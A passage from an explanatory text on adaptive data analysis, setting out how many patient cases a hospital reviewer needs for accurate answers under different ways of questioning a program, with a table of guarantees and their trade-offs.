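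Even at the lower rate, the reviewer would need less than seven seconds to take in the 65 bits that 10,000 cases allow at a tolerance of 5 points. After about 48 minutes of reading, the bound would no longer rule out any error. These rates are averages, and much of what she reads won't affect her questions, but slow reading alone still can't support a guarantee.

### Which guarantee suits which overseer

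No single class of tests covers all these kinds of overseer. The following table shows how the theorems apply to what each kind does and what each must give up to get a guarantee.

| What the overseer does | What restores a guarantee | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions she could have listed | A menu registered before anyone opens the files | Questions that occur to her later |
| Invents questions in response to yes-or-no answers | A limit on the total number of answers, across all sessions and reviewers | Reading the cases and seeing exact scores |
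| Reads the cases, then asks short questions | A margin for every short question, with grading fixed in advance | Long questions, and freedom to reinterpret them |
| Keeps notes and takes advice from people or AI systems that have seen earlier cases | Fresh cases for each session | Precision, and time while outcomes come in |
| Combines several answers about one patient | A class of tests closed under combination | Questions about anything the class leaves out |

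The rows differ greatly in how many cases they require. Suppose the hospital plans 50 sessions of 20 yes-or-no questions and wants all the answers to be accurate within 3 points at once. A registered menu of a million questions requires about 9,700 cases in total. If the reviewer invents her questions and reuses one set of cases, she needs about 390,000. If she uses fresh cases for every session, she needs about 12,000 per session, or about 600,000 in total, but she can read each set as closely as she likes once its session is over and discuss it with anyone.

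The last row concerns how the program treats individual patients, so checking more cases doesn't remove its limit. For example, she can never ask about sex if the class contains only tests on age band and survival.

Adding noise protects the answers without requiring a description of the overseer. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) extends this protection to some questions more general than averages. But 10,000 cases are too few for a useful guarantee, as the earlier comparison of methods showed.

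A reviewer can also divide her work so that different guarantees apply to different parts. She might read half of the 10,000 files, discuss them with colleagues and an AI system, then write 20 questions to test on the other half, which none of them has seen. The margin for those 20 answers is 2.6 points. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, a fresh agent tried to reproduce each checkpoint's result from a description of at most 128 tokens. It failed for all 38 overfitted checkpoints and for only six of the other 64. The reviewer could likewise summarise a suspected fault in a few sentences and ask someone who has never seen her files to look for it in new ones.
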